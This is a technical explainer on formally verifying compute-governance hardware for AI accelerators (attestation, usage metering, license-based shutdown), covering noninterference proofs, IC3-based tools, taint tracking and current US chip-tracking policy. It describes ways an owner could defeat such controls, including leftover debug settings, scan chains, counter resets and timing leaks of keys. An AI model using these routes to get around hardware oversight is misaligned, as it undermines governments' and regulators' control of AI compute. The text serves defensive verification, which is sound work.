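# Information-flow verification of compute governance hardware on AI accelerators

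## Governance modules on AI chips and what must be checked

Information-flow verification is a set of methods for proving which parts of a digital system can affect which others. An engineer picks a signal inside a chip, such as a secret key, and a place it must not reach, such as an output pin, then tries to prove that no sequence of events can carry any information about the key to the pin. Chip designers have used these methods mainly on cryptographic circuits and secure processors. Compute governance, the regulation of AI through the hardware it runs on, would be another use for them.

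An AI accelerator is a chip built to run the arithmetic of AI training and inference (the everyday use of a trained model). A frequent example is Nvidia's H100, a data-center graphics processor (GPU). Several proposals would give such chips a governance module, a part that attests to what the chip is running, reports how much work it has done, or permits and stops its operation under an agreed rule. Such a module could help address a gap in current regulation. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs, or single arithmetic steps), but regulators depend on the developer's figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of checking that figure.

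A module that closed this gap would have to work inside a machine whose owner may want it to fail. Its reports can be trusted only while its keys stay secret, and it can reliably stop the chip only while no one can bypass its check.

### The three functions and their keys

All three functions rest on digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. If the private key is stolen, nobody can tell a signature made by the thief from a genuine one. On the chip, the keys belong to a small block called the root of trust, which also starts a process called secure boot. When the power comes on, the root of trust verifies the manufacturer's signature on the first piece of firmware (the low-level code that operates the device) and runs that code only if the signature is valid. The firmware then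 checks the next piece in the same way.

Attestation produces a signed statement about the chip's identity and the software or state it is running. The verifier, perhaps a regulator or a cloud customer, sends a fresh random number so that nobody can replay an earlier reply. The root of trust adds measurements, which are short digests of the currently loaded firmware and settings, and signs the number and measurements together with the chip's private key. The verifier then checks the signed report against a certificate from the manufacturer. On the H100, according to Kulp and colleagues at RAND, as cited by Ansari, attestation relies on keys that the manufacturer fuses onto the GPU. In many designs, the chip derives its signing keys from the fused secret instead of signing with it directly, which makes the secret even more valuable. Anyone who learned it could write a program that imitates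 the chip and reports anything they choose.

The same exchange can also limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known location sends the random number and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from a chip less than 150 kilometers away, and the signature identifies the chip. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the calculated limit is larger than it needs to be, but the owner cannot make the chip appear closer than it is unless somebody else holds its key.

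For usage reporting, signals from the arithmetic units, the memory or the clock feed a counter. The module signs the running total on request, with a key that it can store beside the attestation key. The total also needs protection, because an owner who can freeze or reset the counter can falsify the report without stealing a key. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic on its links and power draw. But Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and they can be reached through firmware interfaces. Ansari therefore rates reusing them as the cheapest way to meter a chip and the weakest against a determined adversary. A usage report should give only the total and reveal nothing about the model, the data or the customer.

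In license-based shutdown, the signature is sent to the chip rather than from it. A license is a signed message that authorizes a chip to operate for a limited time or amount of work. The licensor (a manufacturer, a regulator, or several governments acting together) signs it with a private key that never enters the chip. The chip holds the matching public key. In one published design, Petrie's embedded off-switch, this key is stored in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are fixed in the wiring at the factory. The public key need not be secret, but nobody must be able to replace it. When a license arrives, the module checks that the signature is valid and that the license is not an old one. It then loads an allowance and counts it down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts or slows drastically. The module's output is very small, often a single bit that means "permit"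 or "stop", and an attacker who can set that bit directly does not need to break the cryptography.

### Proposals from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues described offline licensing, a scheme in which a GPU with an expired license would fall back to 1 percent of its computing performance. They compared it with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets the buyer of a processor pay to activate features already present in the silicon. Offline licensing was appealing largely because firmware might be enough to implement it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain why this is plausible in *Part II*, the technical volume of a study for the British research agency ARIA. A device with secure boot runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and a device with rollback protection also refuses any firmware whose version number is below a minimum stored in secure memory. A manufacturer could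 therefore issue firmware that requires periodic reauthorization, without designing a new chip, and the licensor could make each renewal depend on evidence that past use had followed the rules. However, outside auditors would have to trust firmware on a proprietary device, where they have trouble confirming that it works as intended.

Petrie and Aarne focus on a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). A Guarantee Processor monitors the accelerator and checks its activity against agreed rules, while a Secure Enclosure protects both from physical tampering. How strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose. For checking past conduct, it is enough that tampering with many devices leaves visible evidence. If the purpose is to back a promise about future use, the enclosure must permanently disable the accelerator before an intruder gets through, since the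 owner could otherwise break the module and keep using the accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne set out 25 requirements for such a system. Many are practical, such as fitting standard racks, tolerating liquid cooling, rarely raising false alarms about tampering, and adding little cost. They roughly guess that an acceptable cost increase would be 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent where regulation demands it, and 20 percent where there is high-level support. A few requirements directly concern information flow. The module must store data confidentially, so that nobody can falsify its claims with a stolen key. It must be able to control the accelerator's use. It must accept a change to its rules if and only if enough of the designated parties have approved it. Third parties must be able to verify that it operates as expected and has no backdoor for surveillance or control.

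In the interlock design, which Petrie and Aarne favor for stronger guarantees, FlexHEG's Guarantee Processor sits on the accelerator's data path, possibly replacing the network interface through which accelerators exchange data. Verification then does not depend on trusting the accelerator's internals. This makes it much easier to prove things about the system, because an H100 has 80 billion transistors and a secret design, whereas the Guarantee Processor could be small and its design public. Ansari notes that FlexHEG's proponents recommend building the processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source root-of-trust designs, but that nobody has yet published how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic passes through such a processor.

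Ansari's feasibility taxonomy, published in April 2026, sorts 20 mechanisms by function (monitoring, verification, enforcement) and grades each as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Several mechanisms have little to do with chip design, such as cloud billing records and site inspections, and these tend to score best. On-chip metering, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches are all graded "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Remote attestation gets two grades, "near-term" if it builds on existing commercial features and "requires R&D" if it has to withstand a state that physically possesses the chip. Ansari based the grades on published literature rather than hardware tests, and took the more conservative view where sources disagreed.

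The grades are hard to reconcile with FlexHEG's timetable. Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that the version built into the accelerator would take one to four years to reach all leading designs. Older chips would then take a further 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development. Retrofitted parts or firmware would be quicker but give weaker protection.

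### What exists now, and what the law may require

Accelerators already on the market have much of what a governance module needs. The H100 has a root of trust, secure boot, attestation and usage counters. Nvidia designed the security features for cloud computing, to assure customers that the data center's operator cannot read their data. In governance, the adversary is the chip's owner, and the features must work across the hundreds or thousands of chips used in frontier training. Ansari reports that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet extend across several chips at once, although Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would support this. A tamper-resistant meter, a license check on an accelerator's arithmetic, and the Guarantee Processor remain designs.

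Location checking has advanced fastest. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own Tensor chips across its data centers (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*), and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports legislation, points to working prototypes on H100s. Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud firms that rent out GPUs, to use the tool against smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location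 Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that puts the tool's precision at about 20 miles at best, and adds that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. These accounts describe ways to monitor chips but not to stop them from running.

US legislation has moved in the same direction. Before there was a bill, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, wanted rules for tracking chips after sale and for preventing chips without a proper export license from booting. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, centers on tracking. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses a draft that avoids mandatory kill switches, prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, and leaves performance throttling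 and telemetry to a later feasibility study.

The Chip Security Act may not require any new circuit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critique by a self-described layperson, quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that text, a "chip security mechanism" may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits count as one. The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require such a mechanism on covered chips that go abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, nonetheless called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that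 they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Act and two other export-control bills were set to join the annual defense bill in the Senate. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval the plan needed. As of December 4, Congress had not voted on the final package. If it passes, attestation will probably be the first part of a governance module to matter, since a chip's location signal is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it.

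### From source text to silicon

Designers first describe a chip in text at register-transfer level (RTL). The description names the chip's registers, which hold their values from one clock tick to the next, and gives the logic that computes each register's next value. A line in a license check might state that `permit` becomes 1 at the next tick if `license_ok` is 1 and `allowance` is not zero. Synthesis software turns this text into a netlist, a list of gates and the wires between them. If `allowance` has 32 bits, the test for whether it is zero becomes a tree of OR gates that combines the 32 bits into one. An AND gate combines that bit with `license_ok`, and a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, holds the result. Layout software then assigns every gate and wire a position, and a foundry transfers the layout to silicon using a series of masks.

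The steps that turn RTL into a finished chip can add paths that the RTL does not show. The most familiar example is the scan chain, which nearly every large chip has. Design tools link the chip's registers into long chains so that the factory can check for manufacturing defects by shifting test values in at one end and reading results at the other. Because a scan chain also connects internal registers to a pin, designers must block access to it, or leave the sensitive registers out, before the chip holds a real key. A proof about the RTL therefore covers the finished chip only if every later step preserves the proven property.

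Most checking of a design is functional testing, in which engineers feed it inputs, usually in simulation, and compare the outputs with the specification. This is a good way to find out whether the chip does what it should, but a poor way to find out whether it also does something else. Suppose a designer adds a debug setting that forces `permit` to 1, so that colleagues can run early samples before any licensing server exists, and nobody removes it. The chip still passes the tests of its license check, accepting valid licenses, rejecting forged ones and stopping when its allowance runs out, because none of those tests enables the debug setting.

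More testing is of limited help. If the setting responds only to one 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion values per second would need about 585 years to try all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities. That covers only one input at one moment, and a chip's behavior also depends on its history. For example, if the logic subtracts from an allowance that is already zero, the register can wrap around to its largest possible value. A test that ends when the chip stops will never reach that state.

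Key leaks are even harder to catch, because every individual run can look correct. For example, a signing circuit might finish one clock cycle later whenever a certain bit of the key is 1. Every signature is still correct, so a test that checks signatures passes with any key. An engineer can detect the dependence only by running the circuit with two different keys and comparing the finishing times. Ordinary tests compare a run with the specification and rarely with another run.

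### The two questions

Verification of a governance module must check whether a protected key can influence anything an outsider can observe, beyond what is intended, and whether an outsider can influence the permit-or-stop decision without valid authorization. Outsiders include the chip's owner, who controls the host computer, its software and the power supply, and who can observe replies, error codes, any memory the host can read, and how long each operation takes.

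Each question has an exception, which causes much of the difficulty. A signature has to depend on the private key, so an attempt to prove that the key affects no output would fail on every working attestation circuit. A license comes from outside and has to change the decision. The proof must allow the legitimate influence and exclude all others, so someone first has to specify exactly which influence is legitimate. Usage reporting falls under both questions. The report must reveal the total without revealing the key, and where the count draws down a license, the owner must be unable to change it except by doing the work it measures or presenting a new license. FlexHEG's condition on updates extends the requirement from the decision to the rules behind it, because an outsider who could rewrite those rules without approval would not need to tamper with the `permit` bit.

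## Noninterference and proof by comparing two copies of a design

Both questions about a governance module concern whether one signal, the source, can influence another, the sink. A design satisfies noninterference, the formal version of "cannot influence", if changing the source while holding all other inputs fixed never changes the sink.

For key secrecy, the source is the key and the sink is whatever the host computer can observe. For the shutdown control, the source is anything the owner can set without authorization, such as a debug input, and the sink is the `permit` bit. As *SecIC3* (Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) points out, confidentiality and integrity are both forms of noninterference, so one proof method works for both.

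### The definition

The simplest case is combinational logic, meaning gates without registers, whose output depends only on the present inputs. Let p stand for the public inputs, s for the secret ones, and f(p, s) for the sink. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, write the condition as:

for all p, s and s′: f(p, s) = f(p, s′)

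With one-bit inputs, the circuit "p AND s" violates noninterference because its output equals s when p is 1. Two runs with p set to 1 and different values of s are enough to show this. The circuit "(p AND s) OR (p AND NOT s)" satisfies noninterference because its output always equals p, even though wires connect s to the output. The definition concerns a circuit's behavior rather than its wiring, which makes it exact but hard to check.

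In a clocked design, registers carry information from one cycle to the next, and a secret that enters in cycle 3 may reach the sink in cycle 300. The definition therefore has to compare whole runs. An input trace lists the value of every input in each cycle from 0 to K, and in a deterministic design it fixes the value of every other signal too. Fan and colleagues require the following for every length K and every two input traces of that length:

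if p(k) = p′(k) in every cycle k up to K, then sink(K) = sink′(K)

Since K can be any length, the sinks must agree in every cycle, so the definition is sensitive to timing. For example, the finishing time of the signing circuit from section 1 depends on a key bit. If the sink is the circuit's `done` signal, its value will differ between two runs whose keys differ in that bit when only one run has finished, so noninterference fails. The definition does not cover effects that the clocked model leaves out, such as power use.

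Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), with operating systems and databases in mind. Their machine has users who issue commands and see outputs. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands from any sequence of commands leaves what the second group sees unchanged. The hardware version changes the secret's value instead of deleting commands.

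Goguen and Meseguer also criticized earlier techniques that traced where information might flow, because analysts had to study many flows that could not occur. Taint tracking, which takes less work than the methods in this section, has the same drawback. Goguen and Meseguer's own approach had four stages: determining a community's security needs, stating them formally, modeling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. They wrote that only the proof is purely mathematical.

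### Why one run is not enough

Anyone can tell whether a run meets the requirement "the chip never computes with an allowance of zero" by inspecting that run alone. Noninterference cannot be checked this way, because a single run does not show when `done` would have risen with a different key.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named such requirements in *Hyperproperties*. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs a system can produce. A limit on average response time is another example, since whether one slow response is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

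The distinction matters when designers turn a loose specification into a detailed implementation. An implementation that only removes permitted behaviors still meets any requirement that concerns single runs. Clarkson and Schneider show that secrecy can be lost this way. A specification might let a system output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with the choice left open. The possible outputs are then the same whatever the secret is. An implementation that always outputs the secret bit stays within the permitted behaviors but leaks the secret. The two-trace definition above avoids this problem because it requires the sinks to match in every pair of runs with equal public inputs, and removing runs cannot create a mismatched pair. Adding runs can create one, which is one reason a scan chain inserted after the proof is a problem.

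A violation of that definition always consists of two finite runs, which makes an automatic proof possible. Clarkson and Schneider proved that if some fixed number of finite runs, k, is always enough to show that a system violates a requirement, then the requirement is equivalent to an ordinary single-run requirement on k copies of the system running side by side. Noninterference needs two copies.

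### Two copies side by side

Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk developed the two-copy construction for programs in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (2004). The simplest form of the construction runs a program and then a copy of it with renamed variables. In hardware, both copies run at once on the same clock.

The engineer duplicates the design, so that each register r becomes r₁ and r₂, and feeds the same public inputs to both copies. The secret inputs are left unconstrained, so the proof must hold for every combination of values they could take in the two copies. If the secret is a key stored on the chip, the key registers can start with different values in the two copies, while every other register starts with the same value in both. The engineer then adds a comparator and asserts that the two sinks are equal in every cycle.

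For combinational logic, the assertion can be checked with a SAT solver, which is software that finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. The solver searches for p, s and s′ such that f(p, s) differs from f(p, s′). Finding such values reveals a leak, and proving that none exist establishes noninterference. Clocked designs need a model checker, which considers every state the pair of copies can reach. If the assertion can fail, it returns two runs with the same public inputs and different secrets, ending in the cycle where the sinks differ.

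The engineer can also add assumptions, such as debug mode being off, but the result then holds only when those assumptions are true. Contradictory assumptions are especially dangerous because they rule out every run, so the assertion passes without being tested.

Self-composition enlarges the state space. A design with n bits of storage has up to 2ⁿ states, and two copies have up to 2²ⁿ. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) quotes Terauchi and Aiken, who found that the tools available at the time could not verify many realistic two-copy software programs and saw strong reasons not to expect much progress. They attributed this to the symmetry and redundancy of the doubled program. Tan and colleagues nevertheless call self-composition the most precise way to check information flow, and the methods they and others published in 2026 exploit that redundancy.

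### A multiplexer that never selects the secret

Tan and colleagues illustrate the proof with a small circuit. A multiplexer, which passes on one of two inputs, feeds an n-bit register r, and r drives the output. A one-bit register s controls the multiplexer. At each clock tick, r takes the public input if s is 0 and the secret if s is 1. Because of other logic or an assumption about the inputs, s is always 0, so the secret never reaches r even though the circuit contains a path from one to the other.

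Duplicating the design gives four registers, s₁, r₁, s₂ and r₂. Both copies receive the same public input, each has its own secret, and the assertion is that r₁ equals r₂. If r₁ and r₂ both start at 0, the obvious proof is by induction, showing that they are equal at the start and that if they are equal in one cycle, they are equal in the next.

The induction fails. Consider a state in which r₁ and r₂ are both 0 but s₁ is 1. The outputs match, but at the next tick the first copy's secret enters r₁ and they can differ. The real circuit never reaches this state, but the assertion "r₁ equals r₂" does not rule it out. The proof needs a stronger statement:

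s₁ = 0, s₂ = 0 and r₁ = r₂

At the start, r₁ and r₂ are equal, and s₁ and s₂ are 0. If this holds in one cycle, both multiplexers pass on the same public value, so r₁ and r₂ remain equal, and s₁ and s₂ remain 0. Such a statement is an inductive invariant, meaning that it is true at the start, every clock tick preserves it, and it implies the assertion. Checking it requires reasoning about only one tick, but the result covers runs of any length.

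The proof depends on s being 0. If the engineer only assumed this, and a debug command on the finished chip can set s to 1, the secret still leaks even though the proof contains no error.

### How IC3 finds an invariant

A person can see the two missing facts about the multiplexer immediately, but for a processor with thousands of registers, software has to find such facts. The usual algorithm is IC3, also known as property directed reachability (PDR), which Bradley's *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* introduced in 2011.

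IC3 maintains a series of frames, each of which is a set of states. Frame 0 contains the starting states. Frame i contains every state the design can reach within i ticks, usually along with many that it cannot reach. IC3 keeps removing unreachable states until the frames are accurate enough to prove the assertion.

IC3 first looks in the newest frame for a state that could violate the assertion one tick later. It then uses a SAT solver to check whether any state in the previous frame leads to that state. If none does, IC3 can remove the state. Removing states one at a time would take far too long, so IC3 first discards as many details of the state as it can while the solver still finds nothing in the previous frame that leads to a matching state. The remaining details form a cube, a short list of bits with required values, such as "s₁ is 1". Removing the cube removes every state that matches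 it.

If the solver finds a predecessor, IC3 tries to remove that predecessor first, working backward as far as necessary. A chain of predecessors that reaches a starting state is a violation. Once the newest frame contains no dangerous states, IC3 adds another frame and carries forward every removal that remains valid. When two neighboring frames become identical, the accumulated removals form an inductive invariant, which completes the proof.

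Bradley's *Understanding IC3* uses a small example to show why some facts have to be carried forward together. Two numbers, x and y, start at 1. At each step, x becomes x + y and y becomes y + x, and the claim is that y never falls below 1. Knowing only that y is at least 1 does not prove that it stays so, because x might be −1. Knowing only that x is not negative does not prove that it stays so, because y might be negative. Only the two facts together are inductive. The same can happen with two copies of a circuit, where the two counters agree because their controllers agree, and vice versa. IC3 can find such combinations because it can carry whole groups of removals forward at once.

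IC3 needs many steps to establish that two registers are equal, because a cube can only list bit values and cannot express "r₁ differs from r₂". For each bit, IC3 has to remove the case where r₁ has a 1 and r₂ has a 0, and then the opposite case. An n-bit register requires at least 2n removals, or 128 for a 64-bit register, and each removal can trigger its own backward search. A large design may need many such equalities.

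### Bounded results

A model checker that runs out of time may still have shown that the assertion holds for the first n cycles. Bounded model checking aims for this result directly, by writing out the logic once for each cycle and using a SAT solver to search for a violation within those cycles. Bradley describes the technique as strong at finding errors but "practically incomplete" as a method of proof.

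On a chip running at a billion cycles per second, a 100-cycle bound covers the first tenth of a microsecond after reset. A 32-bit license allowance that loses one unit per cycle takes more than four seconds to run out, so a bounded check that starts from a full allowance ends long before the chip should stop. An inductive invariant covers that moment too, because it holds after any number of cycles.

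### SecIC3

In January 2026, Tan and colleagues published SecIC3, which adapts IC3 to two-copy designs in two ways. First, when SecIC3 removes "s₁ is 1", it also removes "s₂ is 1" without a second search. It can do this because the copies are identical, so swapping their labels turns any unreachable state into another unreachable state. Second, it adds a one-bit register for each pair of corresponding registers to record whether they differ. Proving that this bit is never 1 establishes that the two registers are always equal, with one removal instead of 2n. SecIC3 looks for cubes in which it can substitute the new bit and uses the solver to check whether each broader cube is still unreachable.

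The evaluation of SecIC3 used ten open-source designs, with a limit of one hour per run. All ten properties concern timing. For example, the operands of the arithmetic units must not affect when the "result valid" signal appears, and register contents in the two processor cores must not affect when instructions complete. In the table, each size includes both copies of the design, and each time is the fastest from any setting.

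| Design | Registers | Gates | Unmodified IC3 | SecIC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor, 8-bit | 38 | 836 | 7.1 s | 0.8 s |
| Modular exponentiation, 64-bit | 132 | 1,300 | 0.6 s | 0.3 s |
| Cache | 718 | 5,630 | 970.2 s | 44.0 s |
| Integer multiplier, 64-bit | 530 | 7,926 | 2.7 s | 0.1 s |
| Floating-point adder | 488 | 8,695 | 249.0 s | 44.8 s |
| Floating-point divider | 836 | 9,531 | first 62 cycles only | first 103 cycles only |
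| Floating-point multiplier | 512 | 18,128 | first 14 cycles only | first 15 cycles only |
| Sodor processor core | 4,004 | 51,063 | 1.5 s | 0.4 s |
| Rocket processor core | 9,026 | 123,774 | 4.0 s | 1.8 s |
| Secure enclave with AES encryption | 2,866 | 1,199,964 | 92.1 s | 1.9 s |

SecIC3 proved eight of the ten properties, between 2.0 and 49.3 times faster than unmodified IC3, with the largest gain on the secure enclave. However, the comparison is between the best of 14 SecIC3 configurations and the better of two existing tools, and no configuration was best throughout. Some configurations slowed the proofs down, and with one the enclave's proof took 764.5 seconds. An engineer who cannot predict which configuration will work would have to run several in parallel to get the published speeds.

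Size is a poor guide to difficulty here. The enclave has more than a million gates and took two seconds, while no configuration succeeded on the floating-point multiplier, which has 18,128. This is somewhat encouraging for governance modules. A single copy of the enclave is thousands of times smaller than an H100, but a root of trust is also only a small part of its chip.

None of the ten designs has constant timing for all possible inputs, so Tan and colleagues proved it for each design only over a restricted set of inputs. For the Sodor core, they allowed only certain classes of instruction and no branches. A firmware author can use such a proof to identify which instructions are safe to use on secrets, and the firmware then has to keep to them.

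### Guarded equivalence predicates

Requiring a register to hold the same value in both copies at all times is sometimes too strict. A register in a divider might hold a secret from the previous operation but affect the output only during the next one, after a new value has replaced the secret. Between operations the register's values differ in the two copies, but nothing reads the register then, so the design is secure. The bit that SecIC3 adds for this register is 1 whenever the values differ, so a proof that the bit is never 1 would fail.

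*Guarded Equivalence Predicates for Scalable Formal Hardware Information-Flow Verification* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) attaches a condition to the equality. The algorithm tries to remove the cube "the unit is in this phase and the registers differ". It guesses conditions from the states that are blocking the proof, for example by trying every combination of values for the control bits that appear in them most often. IC3 then has to prove each guarded cube unreachable by its ordinary procedure, and it drops the guess if it cannot. A bad guess therefore wastes time but cannot make a false proof succeed.

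The evaluation used the ten SecIC3 designs and two new ones, built to contain equalities that matter only in certain phases. Under a 30-minute limit, the new method proved the floating-point divider secure in 34.2 seconds, while the best SecIC3 setting had timed out on it. The new method also proved one of the two added designs secure, which SecIC3 could not do, and was up to 10.8 times faster than SecIC3 on some other designs.

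The guesses can also slow verification. On one of the two underlying tools, SecIC3 took 5.4 seconds for the Rocket core, while the fastest guarded setting took 123.2 seconds. The floating-point multiplier remained unsolved. Dai and colleagues suspect that it is difficult because of its wide arithmetic, which no condition on control signals will simplify.

### Proof steps from a language model

Three months later, the same group at the University of Virginia published a system that gets its guesses from a language model. *SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) observes that a human expert often sees at once why a design is secure, while a solver must process an enormous number of gates. The system prompts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for the expert's insight and checks it with a conventional solver. The model can propose two kinds of help.

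The model can propose a summary to replace a complicated block of logic. For example, a multiplier protected by masking splits each secret into random shares. The shares differ between the two copies, and the logic that combines them is very hard for a solver to analyze. But the proof only needs the output shares to recombine to the correct product. The model proposes this property as a law, along with a stand-in for the multiplier that may output any shares obeying it. The solver must then prove that the real multiplier obeys the law and that the two-copy assertion holds with the stand-in installed. Because the stand-in can produce every output the real multiplier can, the two proofs together cover the original design.

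The model can also suggest candidate equalities, each stating that a public control signal, such as a counter or phase indicator, has the same value in both copies. The solver must prove these equalities on the real design, along with the original assertion, rather than assume them. Like "s₁ = 0" in the multiplexer example, they make an induction succeed that would otherwise fail.

Finding helpful facts takes insight, but the solver can check them mechanically, so the model that proposes them need not be trusted. If the model proposes a false law, the solver will fail to prove it for the real block. If the law is true but too weak, the main proof will fail. If the model wrongly claims that two signals are equal, the joint proof will fail. In each case, the system sends the error back to the model for another attempt, so a bad proposal only delays the proof.

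A more serious risk is that the solver could correctly prove the wrong property. The model also writes the files that set up the proof, and a mistake there might leave the solver with nothing to check. The controller, which is an ordinary program, therefore rejects any change to the original assertion and any new assumption. In two trial runs, the solver must also refute a deliberately false law and detect a leak planted in the design. If it fails either trial, the setup is faulty. But the model writes these trials too, and they catch only the kinds of mistake they were designed to catch, so confidence in the result depends on the controller as well as the solver. People still have to choose the source, the sink and the assumptions.

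Dai and colleagues tried nine cases, several based on parts of OpenTitan. The largest speedup, 603 times, was on a masked adder, whose proof time fell from 1,224 seconds to about two. A check on hashing logic went from 8,020 seconds to 26. Two cases that had timed out after 12 hours were fully proved, one in 55.8 seconds and the other, a small cipher, in 13.0. The cipher needed both kinds of help and still timed out after 12 hours with either one alone.

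These speedups are relative to unmodified IC3, not SecIC3 or guarded predicates, and they exclude the model's running time. One round of proposals takes about 25 seconds, and most cases need one to four rounds. Including one round reduces the 603-fold speedup to about 45-fold and leaves little gain on the easiest case, which unmodified IC3 solved in 39.3 seconds. The added time makes little difference for the two cases that timed out.

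The 55.8-second proof covers Ibex, the small processor core used in OpenTitan. It shows that a secret word in data memory cannot influence when the core accesses memory or which addresses it uses, as long as the core runs one fixed program written to take constant time. A governance module's firmware would need its own proof, and a new one after any update that changed how it handles secrets.

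## Taint tracking from gates to whole processors

Self-composition finds a flow by comparing two copies of a design, but taint tracking needs only one. It adds a taint bit to each signal. The bit is 1 if the source may have influenced the signal's current value, and 0 if it cannot have. The engineer sets the source's taint bits to 1 and those of all other inputs to 0, then checks whether the sink's taint bit can ever become 1.

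Extra circuitry called taint logic computes these bits. Each gate gets a companion circuit that computes the taint of the gate's output from the taints of its inputs and, in more precise versions, from their values too. Each register gets a second register for its taint, so the taint stays with the data from one clock cycle to the next. Taint logic reads the original circuit but never changes it, and engineers who add it only for verification remove it before the chip is made.

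### Two rules for an AND gate

Let y = a AND b, and write aₜ, bₜ and yₜ for the taint bits. The naive rule marks the output whenever either input has a mark:

yₜ = aₜ OR bₜ

This rule never misses a flow, but it reports some that cannot occur. If a is an untainted 0, then y is 0 whatever b does, so nothing about b can get through. Tiwari, Wassel and colleagues (2009), in *Complete Information Flow Tracking from the Gates Up*, derived a precise rule from the gate's own truth table. For each combination of values and taints, they held the untainted inputs fixed, tried every value of the tainted ones, and marked the output if it ever changed. The 16 resulting rows simplify to:

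yₜ = (aₜ AND b) OR (bₜ AND a) OR (aₜ AND bₜ)

The two rules differ when only one input has a mark. Here b is tainted and a is not:

| Value of a | Effect of changing b | Naive yₜ | Precise yₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, y stays at 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | y changes too | 1 | 1 |

The third term of the precise rule covers the case where both inputs are tainted zeros. Changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, but Hu, Oberg and colleagues (2011) point out in *Theoretical Fundamentals of Gate Level Information Flow Tracking* that changing both turns it into a 1, so the output must be marked as tainted.

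The difference grows with the size of the circuit. If a circuit combines a 32-bit secret with a mask that keeps only the two lowest bits, the naive rule marks all 32 output bits and the precise rule marks two. The naive rule does even worse on registers that feed back into themselves. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of a one-bit counter with a reset input. Under the naive rule, once the counter is marked it stays marked, because its next value always depends on its present one. Under the precise rule, an untainted reset sets the counter to a known 0 and clears the mark. Verifying a governance module that wipes a key register after signing would require the precise rule for the same reason.

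However, the precise rule adds several gates for each AND gate in the design and needs the data values as inputs, while the naive rule adds only one OR gate. Some rules fall in between, such as yₜ = aₜ OR (a AND bₜ), which uses a's value but not b's.

### Signals that split and meet again

Even if every gate has the precise rule, the circuit as a whole can raise a false alarm. Fan and colleagues show this with three AND gates and an inverter:

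y = (c AND d) AND (NOT c AND d)

The source is c, d is public, and u and v are the two bracketed signals. Since c and NOT c are never both 1, u and v are never both 1 either. So y is always 0, and no information can flow from c to y.

Now let c be 0 and d be 1, so u is 0 and v is 1. An inverter passes taint on unchanged, so c and NOT c are both tainted. Because d is an untainted 1, the first two gates pass the taint to u and v, which is correct because changing c would change both. The last gate then has two tainted inputs, and its precise rule marks y as tainted. The rule treats u and v as if they could change independently, but whenever one rises, the other falls.

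Engineers call this pattern, in which a signal splits and its two paths later rejoin, reconvergence. It also affects the circuit "(p AND s) OR (p AND NOT s)" from section 2, a multiplexer whose output always equals p because s chooses between two copies of p. Real chips contain huge numbers of multiplexers. If an engineer builds the taint logic for a multiplexer gate by gate, a tainted select signal marks the output as tainted even when both data inputs are untainted 1s.

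For a multiplexer that chooses between a and b, adding the redundant term "a AND b" to its logic solves this problem without changing its function. When a and b are both untainted 1s, the new term is also an untainted 1, which holds the output of the final OR gate at 1 and blocks the taint. Hu, Oberg and colleagues proved that this works in general if the logic includes every prime implicant, meaning every irreducible combination of input values that forces the output to 1. But the number of prime implicants can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. According to the survey *Hardware Information Flow Tracking* (Hu, Ardeshiricham and Kastner, 2021), generating precise taint logic for arbitrary circuits is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for every large design.

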